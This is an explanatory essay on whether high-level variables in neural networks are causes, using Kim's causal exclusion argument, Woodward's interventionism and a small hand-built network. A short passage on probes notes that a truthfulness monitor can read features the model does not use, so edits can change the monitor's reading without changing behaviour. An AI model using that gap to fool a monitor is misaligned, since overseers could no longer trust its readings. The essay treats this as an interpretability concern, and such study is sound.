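# Higher-level causes in neural networks: causal exclusion and causal emergence

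## High-level variables in a neural network and whether they are causes

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into a result through stages of simple units that multiply and add. In most AI systems an automatic training process sets the multipliers, so nobody has written down what the stages are for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Their explanations tend to mention things that don't appear in the arithmetic. For example, a researcher might report that a network first computes whether two inputs match, and that this intermediate answer causes the output. "Whether the two inputs match" is a high-level variable, meaning a variable of an algorithm or coarse description whose value depends entirely on the states of many small units in the network.

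Those small units also determine the output, though. Anyone who has all the numbers at one stage can calculate the rest without mentioning the match, so the match can seem to do nothing. Philosophers of mind have a similar puzzle about whether beliefs and pains cause anything if brain states are enough to produce the same effects. Some conclude that a sufficient low-level cause leaves nothing for a distinct high-level one to cause, a view called causal exclusion. Others hold that the high-level variable is a cause too. Advocates of causal emergence go further and argue that, on a suitable measure, the coarse description can show more causation than the fine one.

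Weather, brains and economies raise the same puzzle because they also have countless small parts and useful large-scale descriptions. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers can measure and change every small part of a deep learning model exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. This allows unusually strict tests of causal claims about what happens inside a network.

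### A network as a causal model

A neuron in an artificial network is a variable that holds one number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The forward pass is the whole calculation from the input layer to the output.

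Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism. A variable's mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. A neural network already fits this definition. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1) and Y = f3(H2), where X is the input, H1 and H2 are hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and Y is the output. Only the choice of X is random, and X determines the values of H1, H2 and Y.

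Such equations are causal, and not just arithmetic, because they also determine what happens when one of them is overridden. An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, to see what follows. In a neural network, a researcher can do this with a few lines of code that overwrite an activation partway through the forward pass and let the later layers run as usual. The new value can be anything, including zero. An interchange intervention, which many researchers call "activation patching", is more constrained. It replaces part of the network's internal state with the state it has on another input, so the new values are ones the network actually produces.

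Interventions also give a test for causation, which Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, take from the philosopher James Woodward. On this test, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. A neuron that feeds another through a nonzero weight passes, because changing the first will change the second for some setting of the other variables. It is much less obvious whether a high-level variable can pass.

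### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a neural network by hand that is small enough to check with pencil and paper. It performs a task from psychology in which an animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success.

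The obvious procedure is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two verdicts. As a circuit it has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it differs.
- B2 is 1 if the second pair matches and 0 if it differs.
- C, the output, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

The network has thirteen neurons: four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four (h1 to h4, then g1 to g4) and one output score, y. The coefficients below are its weights, and any weight not shown is zero.

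- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

A score of 0 means C = 1, and a positive score means C = 0. The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference between x1 and x2, and h3 + h4 is the size of the difference between x3 and x4. The sum g1 + g2 measures how far apart those two differences are, and the last two terms subtract almost all of each difference.

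The matrix in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper gives those last two weights as +0.99, which must be a sign error. The sixteen possible inputs fall into four groups of four, and the scores are as follows.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct C | Score with −0.99 | Score with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
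| differs | differs | 1 | 0 | 1.98 |

With the positive sign, the network gets the last row wrong, because the input (0,1,0,1) scores 1.98 and so C = 0 where it should be 1. With the negative sign, the sum for that input is −1.98, ReLU turns it into 0, and all sixteen answers are right. This network is a simplified version of a larger one in *Causal Abstraction*, and the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for the larger network's output confirms the negative sign. It subtracts both terms, each with weight 1 − ε for some small ε. Here ε is 0.01. It cannot be zero, because with weights of exactly −1 an input with one matching pair and one mismatched pair would also score 0, and the network would answer yes to every input.

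The restriction to inputs of 0 and 1 also matters. The neurons accept any real numbers, but if both pairs differ and one difference is less than about half a percent of the other, the score is positive and the answer is wrong.

### Realizers, supervenience and coarse-graining

B1 and B2 are variables of the circuit, and the network has no neuron for either. An abstraction map connects the two descriptions. It is a function that translates low-level states into values of the high-level variables. The map sets B1 to 1 if h1 and h2 are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it sets B2 in the same way from h3 and h4. It translates the output score into C. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to g1 through g4.

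In the second pair, if x3 and x4 are both 0 or both 1, then (h3,h4) = (0,0). If x3 is 1 and x4 is 0, then (h3,h4) = (1,0), and the opposite input gives (0,1). A realizer is a pattern of activations that gives a high-level variable its value on one occasion. So "the second pair matches" has one realizer, (0,0), while "the second pair differs" has two, (1,0) and (0,1). Multiple realization means that a value has more than one realizer, as "differs" does here.

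Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realization with realizers that differ more than these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain, which many philosophers think quite different physical states could realize. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Two patterns across the same two neurons are still enough to rule out the simplest solution to the puzzle for "differs". That solution identifies the high-level value with a single pattern, so that there is only one thing and nothing competes with it. One could identify "matches" with the pattern (0,0), but "differs" can't be identified with (1,0), because that pattern is absent on half the occasions when the second pair differs.

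The map also groups the nine possible states of the first hidden layer (three for each pair of neurons) into four combinations of values for B1 and B2. Grouping many low-level states into fewer high-level states is called coarse-graining, and here it discards the direction of each mismatch.

Supervenience is the relation in which the high-level value cannot change unless the low-level state changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the standard example, nobody can rearrange the colours and shapes of a painting without moving some of its particles. Likewise, B2 cannot go from 0 to 1 unless h3 or h4 changes. The dependence runs only one way, since (h3,h4) can go from (1,0) to (0,1) while B2 stays at 0. Supervenience is not itself a causal relation, because B2 has the value 1 at the same moment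 that h3 and h4 are both 0, whereas x3 and x4 bring about h3 and h4 a moment later.

Trained networks are rarely this simple, because training usually spreads a high-level variable across many neurons that also take part in other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on this task, no set of neurons matched the circuit until researchers rotated the layer's activations into new coordinates. The definitions still apply when variables are spread out in this way.

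### One interchange intervention

Suppose the network's input is (1,1,0,1). The first pair matches and the second differs, so the right answer is no. The first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1), the next is (0,1,0,1), and the score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C = 0.

In a second input, (0,1,1,1), the first pair differs and the second matches. It also scores 0.01, so C is again 0, but h3 and h4 are both 0. Suppose we run the network on (1,1,0,1) again and replace h3 and h4 with their values from the second input before the later layers run. The first hidden layer is now (0,0,0,0), and every later neuron and the score are 0. C is therefore 1, although both inputs give C = 0 when we don't change any neurons.

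The circuit predicts this result. On (1,1,0,1), it has B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and setting B2 to 1 makes C = 1. A circuit is a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree in this way under every intervention that the abstraction map covers. Geiger, Harding and Icard say this circuit is a causal abstraction of its network.

By contrast, swapping one realizer of "differs" for the other changes neither the score nor any later neuron. On input (1,1,0,1), the pair (h3,h4) is (0,1). If we overwrite it with (1,0), its state on input (1,1,1,0), the score remains 0.01, because h3 and h4 affect the next layer only through their sum.

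The map does not cover states that no input produces. For example, no input makes h3 and h4 both equal to 1, since x3 − x4 and x4 − x3 cannot both be positive, but a researcher can force that state. If the map extended to it, the state would count as a match because the two neurons are equal. Yet on an input whose first pair matches, the score is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and C = 0, whereas the circuit would give 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this problem by limiting their claim to values that arise when the network runs on some input.

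### Two meanings of "epiphenomenal"

In the philosophy of mind, epiphenomenalism is the thesis that physical events cause mental states but mental states have no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) presents it as one of the few options left to dualists, who hold that mind and body are distinct kinds of thing, once they grant that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause and that physical effects do not routinely have a second, independent cause. Calling a variable inside a network "epiphenomenal" can mean either of two things, which require quite different evidence.

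A high-level variable can be readable from a network's activations but unused by the network. Researchers often look for a variable by training a probe, a separate small classifier that tries to predict the variable from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond: a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In the pairs network, we can read from h3 and h4, without error, which member of a mismatched second pair is larger, since (1,0) means x3 and (0,1) means x4. But exchanging the two patterns changes nothing downstream, so the direction of the mismatch has no effect on the output.

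Trained networks show the same gap. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, working on sequences of brackets. Probes could recover depth and distance within the bracket structure early in the network, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. In contrast, blocking the single attention link that carried the identity of the bracket on top of the stack (the most recent one still open) made performance collapse. The models had only two layers, and the null result from removing one set of directions is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use depth and distance if it also holds that information elsewhere.

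Activations can also affect a network's output even when a probe recovers little information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects flipped the answer even where probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from some activations, but patching them no longer affected the answer. So probe accuracy alone does not show whether the network uses the activations being probed.

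An experiment can test whether a variable is "epiphenomenal" in this sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. B2 passes this test, as the interchange intervention showed. It also meets three conditions for representing a property, which Geiger, Harding and Icard, like Millière and Buckner, adopt from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and it can get the property wrong. For example, on the input (1,1,1,1), overwriting (h3,h4) with (1,0) makes the network treat a matching pair as a mismatch, so its output is wrong.

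Even if B2 is in use, it may still be excluded in the other sense, because its realizers have already done whatever B2 seemed to do. When C changed from 0 to 1, h4 went from 1 to 0, h3 stayed at 0, and the weights determined the rest, which seems to leave nothing for B2 to do. This is the exclusion problem, which Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets out as four claims that cannot all be true. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) finds the problem in any system with levels of abstraction, not only in minds. Its example is an ordinary computer, where the question is whether the activity of the chip or the video-player program causes a video to play.

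More patching will not answer that question, because the only way to set B2 is to set h3 and h4. Someone who credits B2 with the change in C and someone who credits the two neurons will therefore predict the same score as each other on every run. They disagree about what it takes to be a cause, and they would have to argue that from an account of causation.

### Why the answer matters

For controlling a model, the pressing danger is a variable that can be read from the network's activations but that the network does not use. Suppose a company monitors a language model with a probe for truthfulness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke such a probe down into features, learned directions in the network's activations, and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model's behaviour depends on. An engineer who edits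 the aligned features may therefore change the monitor's reading without changing the model's behaviour. Exclusion does not create this problem, because setting h3 and h4 to zero would still flip the answer even if B2 turned out to be excluded.

The exclusion argument threatens high-level explanations of neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that researchers in one sense already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have all the weights, but lack an account that people can understand and act on. Millière and Buckner make a similar point: describing a language model as one giant composite function could be complete and still explain nothing about why the model behaves as it does in a given context. High-level variables are meant to fill that gap by identifying causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic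 Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the production of explanations that are, among other things, causal and mechanistic. If high-level variables are never causes, much of what the field publishes is at best shorthand for explanations that nobody could read. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, already find causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence, but the exclusion argument would apply even to well-supported interpretations.

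In the pairs network, the inputs (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) both score 0.01 and both get the answer no. If only neurons are causes, the network gave the first answer because h4 was 1 and the second because h3 was 1, so the two answers have different explanations. If B2 is a cause, the network gave both answers for the same reason, which is that the second pair differed.

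## Kim's exclusion argument applied to a network

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for crediting only the low-level causes. He was writing about minds and brains, and in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) he directed the argument at non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones but are not themselves physical properties. A researcher holds the same kind of view about a network if they credit B2 with producing the answer but deny that B2 is any particular pattern of activations.

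### The premises

Kim argues that four claims together imply that mental properties have no effects. One of them, the exclusion principle, makes an exception for overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined when it has two causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment. In *The “Supervenience Argument”*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct the argument line by line and list the assumption that a property and its realizer never overdetermine anything as a separate premise. That makes five premises, and each has a counterpart in the pairs network.

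| Premise | In the pairs network | Cost of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness: the high-level property is not a low-level one | "The second pair differs" is not the pattern (0,1), because (1,0) also realizes it | B2 is the neurons under another description, not a further cause |
| Supervenience | The activations of h3 and h4 fix the value of B2 | B2 no longer describes this network |
| Closure: a low-level event that has a cause has a low-level cause at the same time | Earlier neurons and the weights fix each later neuron | Some activation departs from its equation |
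| No systematic overdetermination | B2 and its realizer are not two independent routes to the score | Every effect of B2 resembles a death from two bullets |
| Exclusion: otherwise, nothing distinct from a sufficient cause is also a cause at that time | If the hidden layer suffices for the score, B2 does not cause it | One score can have two sufficient causes that are not independent |

Kim stresses that closure alone allows non-physical causes to exist alongside physical ones, and that only the exclusion principle rules them out. In Weslake's version for causal models, closure means that every event has a complete explanation in some model that contains only physical variables. Applying this to a brain assumes that future science will find such a model, but the pairs network already has one in the nine equations for h1 to y.

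However, the equations describe an undisturbed forward pass. Kim observes that biology is not closed, since radiation can make cells mutate. Similarly, a memory fault can change an activation from outside the network's arithmetic.

The exclusion principle doesn't favour either level. Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that it often rules out the lower-level realizer as a cause, and Erik Hoel, a proponent of causal emergence, uses it to argue for coarse descriptions.

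### The two stages

The argument starts by supposing that one high-level property causes another. Take the input (1,1,0,1), where the first pair matches and the second differs, and suppose that B2 = 0 caused C = 0. (B2 does not settle C alone, so the first pair's match stays in the background throughout.)

Stage 1 concerns the effect. C supervenes on the score, and a score of 0.01 makes C = 0 whatever happened earlier. Kim sees a tension here, because B2 and the score both seem responsible for C. He thinks the only acceptable way to resolve it is to say that B2 caused C = 0 by causing the score. He holds that, in general, something can cause a supervenient property only by causing one of the properties it depends on. Relieving a headache, for example, requires acting on the brain.

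Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sees no tension between a property having a cause at its own level and depending on a lower level, but he does not dispute the conclusion. The philosopher Neil Campbell would reject this whole stage of the argument and hold that causes at one level need not have effects at the level below. That is hard to accept for the pairs network, because C is only a way of reading the score.

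Stage 2 concerns what caused the score. The first hidden layer was (0,0,0,1), which, given the weights, was enough to make the score 0.01. If B2 also caused the score, then the score had two sufficient causes at the same moment. These causes are distinct and do not overdetermine the score, so the exclusion principle requires us to reject one. Kim says we must reject the high-level one. If we rejected the neurons instead, closure would again require a low-level cause of the score, and we would face the same choice.

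The only causal process left runs from the hidden layer to the score, and B2 and C supervene on its two ends. The link between B2 and C is still lawful and still supports predictions about what would have happened otherwise. But Kim compares such links to the successive shadows of a moving car, where the first shadow does not cause the second.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that the contradiction appears before Kim uses closure. The argument against B2 requires only that the hidden layer be sufficient for the score, so memory faults elsewhere don't weaken it.

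### Identifying the variable with a function of activations

Kim would give up distinctness, at least for mental properties that can be defined by their causes and effects. (He thinks conscious experience can't be defined this way.) He defines such a property by its causal role and then looks for the states that play that role. If someone is in pain because they are in a certain neural state, that pain is nothing more than that instance of the state, and it has all of the state's effects. Likewise, B2's being 0 on the input (1,1,0,1) would be nothing more than (h3,h4) being (0,1), and it would cause the score of 0.01.

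Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that Kim's premises establish only that any mental event with effects is also a physical event, which many non-reductive physicalists already believe. The premises establish no more because distinctness is a claim about properties, while exclusion is a claim about events. To reach a stronger conclusion, Kim has to assume that instances of different properties are always different events, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think this begs the question.

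Identifying each instance of B2 with the state that realizes it lets B2 have effects, but it doesn't supply a common reason why the inputs (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) both get the answer no. Kim accepts the parallel result for pain. He says that pain, as a kind, is as causally varied as its realizers and lacks the unity of a scientific kind. In the same way, "the second pair differs" would be a single label for two different causes, one for each input.

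A researcher who wants a single cause can identify B2 with a function of the activations. In every state that an input produces, B2 = 1 − (h3 + h4). As Block reports, Kim regards disjunctive properties, such as being either (1,0) or (0,1), as properties in name only. But Kim also says there is no reason to count two realizers as distinct if they do not differ causally. In the pairs network, the two realizers of "differs" have different causes but the same effects. By Kim's test, B2 is therefore a better candidate for identification than pain. The case for identification is weaker when training has made a variable's realizers only roughly interchangeable.

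Identification would be simpler still if each high-level variable had its own neuron, and two recent findings may seem to suggest that this is so. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

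Even a neuron that tracks a single variable may not be identical to that variable. In the pairs network, g4 is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. On the input (1,1,0,1), setting g4 to 0 raises the score from 0.01 to 1 but the answer is still no, whereas setting B2 to 1 changes the answer to yes. The other neurons in g4's layer also depend on whether the second pair differs, and changing g4 does not change them.

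### Accepting two sufficient causes

Someone could instead keep B2 distinct and say that the score has two sufficient causes. Kim answers, in a passage that Marras and Yli-Vakkuri quote, that overdetermination normally involves separate causal chains that meet at one effect, and that supervenience rules out such separate chains. When two bullets strike a victim at once, either could have hit without the other, but B2 cannot be 0 unless h3 and h4 are in one of the two patterns that realize it.

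Block quotes another reply from Kim's earlier work. Kim supposes that the physical cause is absent and everything else stays as close as possible to how it was. If the mental cause were sufficient, it would produce the physical effect without any physical cause, and closure would fail. Block objects that in the closest such case, a different realizer of the mental cause may have produced the effect. If Cain and Abel had spent ten years eating food made of different but similar molecules, their bodies would have consisted of different molecules, and the strangling would still have killed Abel.

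The pairs network supports Block here. If (h3,h4) is (1,0) instead of (0,1), B2 is still 0 and the neurons still produce a score of 0.01. If it is (0,0), B2 has changed too. B2 is never 0 without a realizer, so the breach of closure Kim describes can't happen.

If B2 and its realizer are so closely tied, it is also unclear why one should exclude the other as a cause. Kevin Morris reviews this debate in Horgan and McLaughlin's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2022), a memorial volume named after Kim's book. Kim called the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth", but Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane offer a counterexample. When a hammer rests on soft clay, both the hammer and its head make the dent, yet they are not separate causes in the way two bullets are.

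Morris accepts that two such causes involve no contradiction, but defends exclusion on grounds of simplicity. Two bullets each have their own effects, such as separate noises, whereas a high-level cause, if it exists, never has an effect that lacks a sufficient low-level cause, so positing it looks superfluous. B2 fits that description because everything it could explain in the later layers also follows from the neurons. But Morris grants that philosophers dispute how much simplicity counts against things that the lower level already guarantees. B2 adds no neuron or weight to the network, so leaving it out saves little, and the two answers it explained together would then need separate explanations.

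### Production and dependence

Both of those replies treat causing as work that one thing does and another might duplicate. On a dependence view, a cause is, roughly, something that would have made the effect different if it had been different itself. On the input (1,1,0,1), C would have been 1 if B2 had been 1. This is enough to make B2 a cause, whatever else is true of the neurons.

Kim instead means production, in which one event generates another. He notes that an event can produce an effect that doesn't depend on it. When two bullets hit at once, each may produce the death even though the death depends on neither. Kim takes such cases as evidence that production is closer to the core idea of causation. He also objects that dependence theorists don't explain why the effect would have been different, and that they can't distinguish real causes from the car's shadows. He argues that human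 agency requires production, because people act only if their intentions bring about their movements.

The philosopher Andrew Russo uses physiology to dispute that last claim. The pathway from intention to movement includes double prevention, in which one event stops something else from blocking the effect. The chain therefore runs through an absence, which cannot produce anything. If so, ordinary bodily action does not meet Kim's standard either. Morris reports that Barry Loewer doubts that production has a secure place even in physics. Woodward argues that his intervention test for causation does not support exclusion.

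Production is an awkward standard for neurons too. On the input (0,0,0,0), all thirteen neurons are 0, and the network answers yes. If inactive neurons can't produce anything, then h3 and h4 didn't produce that answer, and Kim can't replace B2 with a low-level producer. He could appeal to the hardware, where a stored zero is a physical state that affects what the processor does next, but then the neurons' causal status would depend on something at a lower level.

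### The drainage objection

A neuron in a running network is itself a high-level variable, because its activation is a number that different chips and number formats store in different physical states. So if neurons exclude B2, arithmetic operations should exclude neurons, transistors should exclude the operations, and particles should exclude the transistors.

Block makes this objection about minds. He finds it hard to believe that causation takes place only at the bottom level of physics and not in psychology, physiology or chemistry. Physics also may not have a bottom level, in which case the argument seems to imply that nothing ever causes anything. Block imagines a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies who argues that nobody has settled whether cancer ever kills people, because physicists haven't settled whether there is a bottom level. Since that is absurd, Block concludes that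 the exclusion principle is false.

Kim had already replied to this worry in 1998, in passages that Block quotes, by distinguishing levels from orders. Levels are based on composition, so a person is on a higher level than a cell. Orders rank the properties of a single thing. For example, Socrates' goodness depends on his honesty and courage, but all three are properties of Socrates. Kim says that a property can be excluded only by another property of the same thing, so the exclusion argument doesn't move causal powers from wholes to their parts. A whole can also have what he calls a micro-based property, which consists in having parts with certain properties in certain relations. Kim identifies such a property with that arrangement of parts, so neither can exclude the other as a cause, just as H2O can't exclude water.

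Block agrees that this stops powers from draining out of people into particles. But Socrates also has mental, neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, each depending on the next, and causal powers could drain down that series without leaving Socrates. Kim concedes that exclusion within a level is still a problem.

The appeal to micro-based properties depends on identifying higher-level properties with micro-based ones, and multiple realization threatens these identities. Block's example is rigidity. Diamond is crystalline and glass is not, but both obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum while they stay rigid. Kim would usually split rigidity into two properties, but Block sees no justification for this when one law covers both.

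Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, defends Kim by arguing that reality has one set of causal facts, which people describe at different scales, and not causal laws at different levels. But if B2 and the neurons are two descriptions of one process, they are not competing causes, and this defence amounts to the identity option.

B2 does not fit neatly into Kim's distinction. Having h3 at 0 and h4 at 1 is a micro-based property of the two neurons together, so it escapes exclusion under Kim's reply. But "the second pair differs" is a property of the same two neurons one order higher, where Kim says exclusion still applies. "The second pair matches" has only one realizer, (0,0), and can be identical with it. B2 would then be a cause when it is 1 but not when it is 0, which would be strange for a single variable.

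One way to avoid this is to count "differs" as micro-based too. Kim's definition allows parts to stand in a relation, and having unequal activations is a relation between h3 and h4. Kim could object that this is two relations, one for each direction of the mismatch. One could reply that the next layer responds to both in exactly the same way. Anyone who treats neurons as causes also can't reject B2 merely because it has several realizers, since a neuron's activation has several too.

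### Experiments on lay intuitions

Block blames the exclusion principle, which Kim defends mainly by saying it is obvious. Kim wrote that the problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested whether non-philosophers share that understanding.

The participants, recruited online in the United States, read about a fictional planet where lizards that eat plants called yorgis get arteritis, a condition of the arteries. (Some participants in the first two experiments read a similar story about rocks.) In one version, all yorgis consist of alpha-molecules, which are heavy and damage the arteries by bumping into them. In the other, some yorgis consist instead of beta-molecules, whose sharp edges tear the arteries. In both versions, a lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules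 and gets arteritis.

In the first experiment, 68 people chose whether this happened because the plant was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. People clearly favoured the molecules when there was one kind of yorgi, but had no significant preference when there were two. If people shared Kim's intuition, having two kinds should have pushed them towards the molecules instead.

That experiment made participants choose between the two explanations, so Blanchard and colleagues let the 322 people in the second experiment answer that both were true. A third experiment had 218 participants, and in it arteritis also took two forms. Alpha-molecules stretched the arteries, and beta-molecules made tiny holes in them. Participants said what caused the arteritis and what caused the holes. The table gives the answers for the cases where yorgis had two realizers and the question used the word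 "caused". It covers only people who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules.

| Effect to explain | Only the molecules | Only being a yorgi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: high-level effect | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Third experiment: arteritis | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| Third experiment: tiny holes | 64% | 8% | 28% |

The researchers also varied the wording, in case people exclude high-level causes only when they think about production. In the second experiment, when asked what "physically produced" the effect, 13% of people chose only the molecules and 77% chose both. The wording did not significantly affect how many gave Kim's answer.

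Most people therefore accept two causes for a high-level effect, contrary to Kim's expectation. For a low-level effect, most exclude the high-level cause, as Kim would. But stage 1 of his argument requires the two judgments to match, because he holds that a property can cause a high-level effect only by causing its realizer. Yet many participants said that being a yorgi caused the arteritis but not the holes that the arteritis consisted in.

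Each story had only two realizers and explained how both worked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people might credit the realizer less if there were many realizers. The results weaken Kim's claim that exclusion is part of the ordinary idea of a cause, but they don't affect Morris's defence, because an appeal to simplicity doesn't depend on what people find intuitive.

The pairs network contains both kinds of case. Each realizer of "differs" leads to the same score, just as both kinds of yorgi led to the same arteritis in the second experiment. If people judged the network in the same way, most would say that the answer "no" was due both to the mismatch and to the particular pattern in h3 and h4. One step earlier, the network resembles the third experiment, because each direction of mismatch in the inputs activates a different neuron. Most people would presumably say that h4 was active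 because x4 was larger than x3, not because the two inputs differed.

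## Whether neurons must be held fixed when a high-level variable is tested

Kim's argument needs the exclusion principle, so anyone who rejects that principle can ignore the argument. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner reaches a similar conclusion without the principle. He starts from interventionism, the account of causation behind both Woodward's test and activation patching. If his argument works, no patching experiment has shown that a high-level variable causes anything, because nobody can intervene on such a variable.

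Several philosophers expected interventionism to settle the exclusion problem by experiment. Lawrence Shapiro, for example, proposed to intervene on a mental variable, hold fixed any causes it shares with some physical effect, and see whether the effect changes. Baumgartner argues that Woodward's definitions make such a test impossible.

### Woodward's definitions

In the account Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in a chosen set stay fixed. X can therefore be a direct cause relative to one set but not another. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and changing X would change Y while everything off the chain stays fixed. X is a cause without qualification if it is a direct or contributing cause relative to at least one set.

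Not every way of changing X is an intervention. To be an intervention on X with respect to Y, a manipulation has to meet four conditions:

- It causes X to take its new value.
- It cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.

The last two conditions rule out misleading experiments. In a drug trial, swallowing any pill may make patients feel better, so the treatment affects recovery other than through the drug. Or doctors may give the drug mainly to healthier patients, so treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery. Such a cause, called a confounder, spoils the experiment whether or not the researcher has thought of it. For that reason, Woodward did not make the conditions on an intervention relative to a chosen set of variables.

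### Baumgartner's argument

Take the input (1,1,0,1) again, where the second pair differs and the score is 0.01. To set B2 to 1, a researcher has to change (h3,h4) from (0,1) to (0,0), because B2 supervenes on h3 and h4. Those neurons cause the score through the next layer, and since supervenience is not causation, this route bypasses B2. The change therefore breaks the last two conditions, as does every other way of setting B2. There are then no interventions on B2 with respect to the score, so B2 does not cause it.

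Leaving h3 and h4 out of the chosen set doesn't help, since an intervention must avoid all confounders, not just those in the set. If we put them in, whether B2 is a direct cause of the score depends by definition on what the score would be if B2 went from 0 to 1 while (h3,h4) stayed at (0,1), but no line of code produces that state.

This argument requires much weaker assumptions than Kim's. Its premises are that B2 is distinct from the neurons, that B2 supervenes on them, and that the neurons cause the score. It has no premise about closure or overdetermination. As Weslake notes, it would show that no two variables can share an effect if the value of one necessitates the value of the other.

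However, the same argument could be used to reject either variable. Suppose we first grant that B2 causes the score, and then ask whether the pair (h3,h4) does. On the sixteen inputs, every change to the pair that alters the score also alters B2, because swapping (0,1) for (1,0) doesn't change the score. By the same conditions, the pair would then have no effect. We start with the neurons because we know the weights, and that knowledge doesn't come from Woodward's definitions.

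### Letting the realizers change

Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that exclusion arguments are wrong about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Total cholesterol, for example, is defined as the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol, so nobody would test whether it affects heart disease by trying to raise it while holding both parts fixed. Researchers who test a drug also don't try to vary whether patients take it while holding its chemistry fixed.

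The rule that Baumgartner's argument relies on would also exclude far more than high-level variables. Weslake points out that for any variable, we can define another that is logically tied to it. For instance, let k be twice h4. We can't change h4 while holding k fixed, so if we had to hold k fixed, h4 would have no effects either.

Woodward therefore adds exemptions to both definitions. An intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on, and may affect Y through it. A researcher who tests whether X causes Y need not hold fixed the variables that X or Y supervenes on, or those related to X or Y by definition, but must still control for ordinary causes of Y. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) says that an intervention on a high-level variable also changes its realizer to fit the new value, so the realizer is part of the manipulation rather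 than a potential confounder.

Under the revised definitions, the interchange intervention on (1,1,0,1) is an intervention on B2. It changes h4, as any intervention that sets B2 to 1 must do, but it does not change B1. Because the intervention also changes the answer, B2 is a cause of C.

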